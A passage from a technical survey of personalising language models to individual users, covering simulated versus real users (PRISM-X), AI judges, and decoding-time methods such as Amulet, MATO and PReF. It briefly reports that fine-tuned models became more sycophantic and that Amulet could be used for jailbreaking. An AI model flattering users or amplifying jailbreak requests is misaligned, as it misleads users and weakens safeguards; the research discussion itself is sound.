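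The second half of the result is less secure than the first. The theorems also assume that each user's best response outscores all others by some fixed margin under every candidate reward function. Two reward functions that predict the same choices must then have the same best responses, which appears to rule out the failure the theorem describes. Kang's theorem for fixed datasets doesn't list diversity among its assumptions. These results also concern users already in the data. The case for diversity is simpler when the aim is to serve new users, as in the nurse and student example.

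The online runs in Kang's simulations all used the same diverse population, so they don't test what happens without diversity. The runs had ten simulated users and lasted 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons per user. Errors became rare well before the end, but no real person will answer thousands of comparisons.

### Simulated users and real people

Because real people provide so little data, researchers often simulate them. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on fairness in personalised reward models, simulated 100 users by drawing random weights over ten reward models, and generated 20 examples for each user. The assumption that preferences are weighted sums is true of such users by construction. To make the users more distinct, the paper also drew weights from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.001$. Nearly every user then cares about only one of the ten reward models, so hardly any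 have a trade-off to make.

Other simulations are based on real people. The PRISM dataset contains surveys and conversations from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, with 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate these 1,500 people, with 50 simulated users judging each pair of responses. This produced about 110,000 preferences, more than the number of ratings from the real participants.

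In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such substitutes work. Two years after the original study, they invited 530 of its participants back to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, and the second had a description of the participant in its prompt. The third was trained on all the PRISM ratings together. The fourth was trained on the same ratings but also had a short list of numbers for each participant, fitted to that person's own ratings.

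Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two. Describing the user in the prompt also used 38 times as many tokens as the personalised model. But the personalised model was only slightly better than the one trained on everybody's ratings, so most of the benefit came from pooled ratings, without modelling individuals separately. One reason may be that 46 ratings are too few to learn much about a person. Another, suggested by Kirk and colleagues, is that different people ask different questions, so a shared model can learn some of their preferences from the prompts alone. The fine-tuned models were also wordier and more sycophantic, so part of their advantage may come from traits that people reward in a short test.

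The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but on individual judgements they matched the participants far less well than the participants matched themselves. The simulated users also raised different topics, resembled each other more than real people do, and were more influenced by where a response appeared on the screen. They may therefore be adequate for finding which method does better on average, but they are much weaker evidence that a model suits a particular person.

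Collecting judgements from real people can be affordable. Participants in *PRISM-X* earned £12 an hour and took 52 minutes on average, which comes to about £5,500 for 67,821 judgements, or 8 pence each. This excludes recruitment fees, the researchers' time and the cost of the original study.

AI judges can also make personalisation look more successful than it is. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used real conversations to test systems that tailor answers to facts they infer about the user. People found the personalised answer no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, while AI judges gave inflated scores. Inferring facts was also harder from real conversations, where the share of problematic inferences was 22 percentage points higher than in synthetic ones. For example, a model concluded from one translation request that the user was learning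 French.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on a modest number of human judgements of such inferences, and it detected the faulty ones better overall than any of five much larger language models. When they sent the flagged inferences back for revision, in a test with 250 of them, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. Reward models trained on human ratings were less successful at judging the quality of the final answers, agreeing only modestly with people.

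## Preferences that are new, unstated or changing

Most of the methods so far assume that users can say how much each of a few known objectives matters to them. Papers that promise real-time personalisation often go further, but they tend to treat three different cases as one. A user may change the weights on objectives the service already measures, want something that no reward model measures, or never state any weights.

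### One user, three demands

Suppose the nurse's chatbot has reward models for completeness and brevity, which the nurse normally weights at 0.2 and 0.8. To write a care plan, the nurse changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.3. MORLHF and MODPO require another training run, unless the developer has already trained a model for similar weights. Parameter averaging only requires recalculating the average, and multi-objective decoding only requires changing two numbers in a formula, which could happen in the middle of an answer.

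The nurse then wants a reassuring explanation to read aloud to a frightened patient. Two answers can be equally complete and brief while one comforts the patient and the other alarms them, so no weights on the existing objectives can capture this preference. All four methods need people or an AI to judge which responses are more reassuring, and then further training. Averaging and decoding need only one new model, as Personalized Soups did for each of its two added styles, but training it would take too long to help this patient. PoEM can sometimes avoid the training run, but it still needs responses scored for reassurance.

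Later the nurse stops adjusting anything and just asks questions, occasionally requesting a shorter answer. None of the four methods has a step that learns from this. Something else has to estimate the weights, which raises the first problem again. If the nurse was choosing the more reassuring answers, and these happened to be short, the estimate will wrongly put weight on brevity.

| Method | New weights | Unmeasured preference | Unstated weights |
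|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | New training run | New labels, reward model and policies | Estimate the weights, then a new training run |
| MODPO | New training run | New labels and policies, usually a new reward model | Estimate the weights, then a new training run |
| Parameter averaging | New average | New labels and one new model | Estimate the weights, then a new average |
| Multi-objective decoding | New numbers in the formula | New labels and one new model | Estimate the weights, then new numbers in the formula |

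### Describing the new objective in words

One way to meet the second demand is to describe the objective in text, since language models have already learned roughly what words like "reassuring" mean. MetaAligner, the rewriting model of Yang and colleagues, does this and learns from pairs of responses compared on several objectives. If the first response is more helpful and the second more honest, the model learns to turn the second into the first when the prompt specifies helpfulness, and the reverse when it specifies honesty. The objectives appear as written descriptions in random order, so a user can add one that was not in the training data.

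To test this, the researchers took LLaMA2-Chat-70B's answers to 2,700 questions and asked MetaAligner to improve them on four objectives it had been trained on. They then added six it had not been trained on, one at a time: specificity, factuality, readability, fairness, repetition and length. GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's reference answers. With a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, adding each objective raised the win rate by 25.2 percentage points for specificity, 17.5 for readability and 14.5 for factuality. The win rate on the six new objectives averaged 48.5% with this rewriter and 61.3% with a 13-billion-parameter one. A 1.1-billion-parameter rewriter helped little.

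The trained objectives still generally did better, so labels remained useful even when a description worked. Adding fairness also made some answers less readable and less factual. The service has to generate every answer twice, once with each model.

### Linear Alignment: using the prompt as a direction

A simpler approach is to put the preference in an ordinary model's prompt, but the model may respond only weakly. *Linear Alignment* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks about famous mathematicians and mentions being a child. The answer barely changes, but the small changes in the next-token probabilities reflect what the model associates with talking to a child.

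Gao and colleagues' method runs the model twice for each token, with and without the stated preference. It treats the difference between the two sets of probabilities as the direction in which a reward for that preference would increase, then moves the model's output scores a chosen distance in that direction. One step can replace many small training updates because a smooth reward changes almost linearly close to the original output. On helpfulness and harmlessness, they report results as good as or better than those of PPO, without training.

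### Amulet: many small steps

A single step is crude if the best output is far away, so Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, take many steps for each token. They argue that a fixed dataset can't keep up with preferences that change with time, culture and context, and that developers can't collect data and retrain for each change. The user states the current preference in the prompt, so Amulet addresses changing preferences but not unstated ones.

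Let $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(a)$ be the probability of token $a$ given only the question and the text so far, and $\pi_1(a)$ its probability when the prompt also contains the preference. At step $t$, the algorithm gives each token a utility:

$$u_t(a) = \alpha\big(\log \pi_t(a) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(a)\big)$$

Tokens that the preference has made more likely have a positive utility. The next distribution should have a high total utility, but it pays one KL penalty for moving away from the prompted model $\pi_1$ and another for moving away from the previous step. The solution is

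$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta \sum_{i=1}^{t} u_i(a) + t\lambda\eta \log \pi_1(a) + \log \pi_t(a)}{t\lambda\eta + 1}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the first penalty and $\eta$ is the step size. Because the formula uses only probabilities that the model has already produced, extra steps don't require running the network again.

Suppose a sentence can continue with a reassuring word or a clinical one. The model gives the reassuring word 20% without the nurse's request and 30% with it. With the paper's settings of $\alpha = \lambda = 2$ and $\eta = 10$, the formula gives these probabilities:

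| Distribution | Reassuring word | Change in log-odds, relative to the prompt's own effect |
|---|---|---|
| No preference stated | 20% | 0 |
| Preference in the prompt ($\pi_1$) | 30% | 1 |
| Amulet, $\pi_5$ | 56% | 3.1 |
| Amulet, $\pi_{20}$ | 74% | 4.5 |
| Amulet, $\pi_{60}$ | 84% | 5.6 |

The multiplier in the last column is the same for every pair of words. If the prompt had left the reassuring word at 20%, it would have stayed at 20% after any number of steps. If the prompt had made the word less likely, Amulet would have lowered its probability further.

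Zhang and colleagues prove that the steps converge when $\eta(\lambda + 1)$ is less than 1, but their settings make it 30. At those settings, the prompt's effect keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The penalty for moving away from the prompted model slows this growth but doesn't stop it, so the number of steps controls how strongly the method exaggerates the prompt. In the experiments, most models did best with 40 to 80 steps and got worse after that. The researchers suspect that too many steps overfit a utility that only approximates what the user wants.

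### Amulet's results

The main experiments used four chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 6,440 questions from four datasets. Each preference was a single word, such as "creative" or "concise", placed in a short instruction. A reward model scored how well each answer followed the instruction. The table gives average scores for the models on which Amulet did best and worst.

| Preference | Llama-3.1-8B: prompt | Linear Alignment | Amulet | Qwen2-7B: prompt | Linear Alignment | Amulet |
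|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 0.34 | 0.43 | **0.56** | 0.34 | 0.35 | **0.37** |
| Uplifting | 0.39 | 0.45 | **0.52** | 0.39 | **0.42** | **0.42** |
| Concise | 0.42 | 0.51 | **0.57** | 0.47 | **0.55** | **0.55** |
| Verbose | 0.31 | 0.35 | **0.44** | **0.32** | **0.32** | 0.30 |

Across all four models, Amulet had the highest score in 75% of the 64 combinations of model, dataset and preference, and Linear Alignment in 20%. With four further preferences (sycophantic, formal, pleasant and complex), Amulet's share fell to 57.8%. Prompting alone was almost never best. Amulet did better when GPT-4o judged the responses than when the reward model scored them. Even with Qwen2-7B, it won 62.2% of the GPT-4o comparisons against Linear Alignment on one of the datasets.

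Amulet took 113 milliseconds per token with 60 steps, compared with 21 for ordinary generation with the preference in the prompt. The extra steps add little time, since Amulet took 102 milliseconds per token with only one step. Running the network a second time should only about double the time of ordinary generation, and Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference to unoptimised code. They describe the computational overhead as negligible, which is true of the extra steps but not yet of the whole method.

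### Amplification and exaggeration

Amulet's main weakness is its dependence on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt must already improve the answer somewhat, and that the method gains little if the model refuses to answer or ignores the preference. It works best when the model has understood the request but responded to it too weakly. If the model has the wrong idea of what reassures a frightened patient, Amulet will amplify that error.

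It is also unclear whether people would like the results. In one example from the paper, the prompt asks how to avoid travel scams and requests an answer that is as verbose as possible. Amulet's answer addresses "peripatetic individuals", describes the task as "unwavelmable", which isn't a word, and puts many phrases in bold. The ordinary prompted answer is long but usable. In another example, a user asks for a concise explanation of what happens if you give a man enough rope. Amulet's answer treats the idiom as a real danger to life, while Linear Alignment's explains the figure of speech. An automatic judge that scores answers on signs of the requested style may reward answers like Amulet's, and the paper has no human evaluation to compare against.

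There are reasonable replies to these objections. GPT-4o usually chose Amulet even though its instructions told it to prefer answers without unnecessary or irrelevant details. If the style is too strong, a developer can use fewer steps. The utility doesn't have to come from a prompt, because the same formula works with any score for tokens. That score could be based on human feedback, although a developer would then have to collect it. For the nurse, who needs something usable in the next minute, a slightly overdone answer may be better than waiting for a new reward model.

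The method will amplify whatever the user asks for. Zhang and colleagues warn that people could use it for jailbreaking, and one of their own test preferences is sycophancy.

### MATO: several stated preferences at once

Amulet treats the whole prompt as one preference. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *MATO* that this works badly when the prompt contains several preferences. With four preferences at once, Amulet scored lower than plain prompting on all four models in their main test. Their own method separates the preferences and works in three stages for each token.

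First, it turns each written preference $c_k$ into a reward by comparing the model's predictions with and without that preference:

$$\hat r_k(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, c_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This is the implicit reward from DPO, with a prompted model in place of a trained one. It requires no labels, but it only measures how the prompted model interprets the preference.

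Second, MATO adds up each preference's rewards over the text written so far and adjusts the user's weights:

$$w_k^* = \frac{w_k \exp(-\hat R_k/\tau)}{\sum_j w_j \exp(-\hat R_j/\tau)}$$

where $\hat R_k$ is the running total and $\tau$ controls how far the weights can move. A preference that the answer has neglected gains weight. Suppose the nurse gives reassurance and brevity equal weight, and halfway through an answer their totals are 2 and 1. With $\tau = 1$, the weight on reassurance falls to 27% and the weight on brevity rises to 73%.

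Third, it raises the predictions for each preference to the power of that preference's adjusted weight and multiplies the results, as multi-objective decoding does with separately trained models. It also multiplies in the predictions for a prompt that lists all the preferences, which keeps the text coherent. It then amplifies the result with up to 80 steps like Amulet's.

The main test used 945 questions, each with four preferences about style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each preference. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. OPAD is an earlier method that also steers the model by comparing prompts.

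| Method | Answers scoring at least 3 on all four | Average score | Lowest of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences stated | 43% | 3.66 | 2.34 |
| Preferences in the prompt | 70% | 4.19 | 3.23 |
| Linear Alignment | 72% | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Amulet | 60% | 3.79 | 2.94 |
| OPAD | 74% | 4.28 | 3.39 |
| MATO | **75%** | **4.30** | **3.42** |

Most of the improvement came from stating the preferences at all. MATO raised the share of answers that met all four preferences by five percentage points over prompting, but by only one over OPAD. The gain over prompting was larger on Qwen3-32B, from 78% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a second AI judge, gave lower scores but ranked the methods in much the same order.

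MATO also responded better to changes in the weights. Luo and colleagues varied the balance between helpfulness and humour and scored the answers with reward models. Writing the weights into the prompt gave high scores but an uneven front, so users had little control over the balance. MORLHF, Rewards-in-Context and multi-objective decoding gave smooth fronts but generally lower scores. MATO had high scores and a more even front. It needed no training, while the models for MORLHF took 144 hours to train and those for multi-objective decoding took 131 hours.

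### What MATO's rewards measure

The rewards that MATO derives from prompts put different preferences on different scales, a problem MORLHF's reward models share. If the model reacts more strongly to the word "brief" than to "reassuring", the totals will differ even when the answer satisfies both equally well, and the weights will shift unnecessarily. Luo and colleagues say they haven't shown that the rewards are comparable across objectives. They did compare how the rewards and AI judges ranked the preferences, and found 66 to 72% agreement.

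Running totals also grow with the length of the answer, so an early imbalance can keep affecting the weights long after the answer has corrected it. In a test with 100 questions, an average that gave more weight to recent tokens did slightly better than the total. A user who deliberately chooses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 may not want them adjusted. With $\tau = 1$, a difference of 1.4 points between the totals is enough to make those weights equal.

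Automatic scoring is a concern here too, and no human evaluators took part. One task was to write a sentence using the words "bench", "kid", "line", "ride" and "sit". MATO's answer began with the bare list of words, "The bench kid line ride sit", then described children in a public space. GPT-4o gave it 4 out of 5 for style and 5 for background knowledge. However, GPT-4o also scored how well the answers met the original request, ignoring the preferences. MATO got 4.33 on Qwen3-8B, against 4.28 for prompting and 4.30 with no preferences, so these scores show no general loss of usefulness.

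### Inferring weights from a few choices

Amulet and MATO need the user to describe the preference. If the nurse doesn't describe one, a service can show pairs of answers and estimate the weights from the nurse's choices.

Each choice has two possible outcomes, so $n$ choices can distinguish at most $2^n$ sets of weights. Identifying one of the 66 sets for three objectives would therefore take at least seven perfectly reliable choices, and identifying one of the 92,378 for ten objectives would take at least 17. Real choices are noisy, so a practical method has to settle for approximate weights or use few objectives.

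*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* presents PReF, which needs about 10 to 20 choices from a new user. Like other methods that learn objectives from many people's overall choices, it starts with a few shared reward functions. These are fixed when a new user arrives, so estimating the user's weights on them is ordinary logistic regression.

PReF chooses its questions so that it needs fewer of them. If the nurse has picked the shorter answer five times, a sixth question about length would reveal little. The algorithm instead looks for the pair of answers for which the weights that still fit the nurse's choices give the most different predictions, perhaps a formal and an informal answer of the same length. In the experiments, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

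The researchers tested the method with simulated users who each had two traits, such as preferring long answers. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the personalised answer to the starting model's answer. VPL and PAL are earlier methods that also represent each user by a short list of numbers.

| Method | 5 choices | 10 choices | 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | **83%** | **85%** |
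| VPL | **78%** | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

Twenty-eight volunteers also tested PReF. Each made 15 choices from which PReF learned, and then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalised version of it. They chose the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4 to 76.6%). This is some of the more direct evidence that a few choices are enough to be useful. But the experiment didn't include answers personalised for someone else, so the volunteers may have chosen the personalised versions partly for changes that most people would have liked.

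*LoRe* (2025) also builds personal rewards from a small set of shared ones, and reports better predictions for new users than earlier methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) takes the same approach, inferring a user's reward from one set of choices and applying it to another. It also considers how uncertain the estimate is, which matters because very different weights can fit the same ten choices.

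How finely to describe users is an open trade-off. With 40 choices per user, PReF gained little from more than six reward functions, because each extra function adds a weight to estimate. *PrefReward* (2026), by contrast, builds user profiles from preference labels and got better results with 41 labels than with 5 or 10. Its scores measure overlap between the generated text and a reference text, so the two findings aren't directly comparable.

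None of this removes the second demand. If the shared functions don't capture reassurance, no number of choices will reveal how much the nurse values it. Changing preferences are also a problem, because PReF's estimate counts every choice equally, however old. A nurse who moves from the ward to a teaching job and now wants longer answers would have to make enough new choices to outweigh the old ones. A developer could give old choices less weight, but the estimate would then depend on less data and be noisier.

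### Prompts, custom instructions and memory

All these methods compete with features people already use in commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, which let users write standing instructions, choose a tone, and have the assistant remember details from earlier conversations. The nurse can type "make this reassuring" and get an answer at once, which meets the second demand without labels or training. A tone setting works like a small set of presets. Memory is an attempt to meet the third demand, but it risks the wrong inferences that *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* found.

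In the PReF experiments, answers based on inferred preferences scored higher than answers based on stated ones. Participants in the PRISM study had written their own instructions for a chatbot. Answers based on these instructions beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five choices and 80.2% after ten. This suggests that people don't describe their own preferences very well. However, AI models played the users and judged the answers, and *PRISM-X* found that such stand-ins match individual people poorly.

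Prompting also becomes less reliable as the list of preferences grows. Luo and colleagues gave a model two to ten preferences for each question, and GPT-4o again scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Number of preferences | Prompting | OPAD | MATO | Seconds per token: prompting | Seconds per token: MATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.31 | **4.33** | **4.33** | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 4.28 | **4.30** | 0.06 | 0.12 |
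| 6 | 3.51 | 3.65 | **3.88** | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 3.10 | 3.15 | **3.36** | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 2.99 | **3.15** | 0.06 | 0.15 |

With two to four preferences, prompting is almost as good as MATO and twice as fast, and Luo and colleagues say it may be the better choice when speed matters. With six or more, MATO has a clearer advantage, but its scores fall steeply too. Some of this decline is probably unavoidable, because the researchers drew the preferences at random from a list that includes opposites such as "concise" and "verbose". The times for MATO assume the model processes all preferences in parallel. Processing ten preferences one after another took 0.56 seconds per token.

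These results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest assistants of late 2026 probably follow long lists of instructions better. Stating the preferences in the prompt raised the share of answers that met all four by 5 percentage points on Qwen3-0.6B, 27 on Qwen3-8B and 30 on Qwen3-32B. But MATO's lead over prompting didn't shrink as models got larger, so better instruction-following doesn't necessarily make methods like it redundant.

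Access is a more immediate obstacle, because Amulet and MATO have to change the model's probabilities before it chooses each token, and outside developers usually can't do that with a commercial assistant. Unless the company that runs the assistant offers such a control, the nurse can only reword the prompt or pass the finished answer to a separate rewriter such as MetaAligner.
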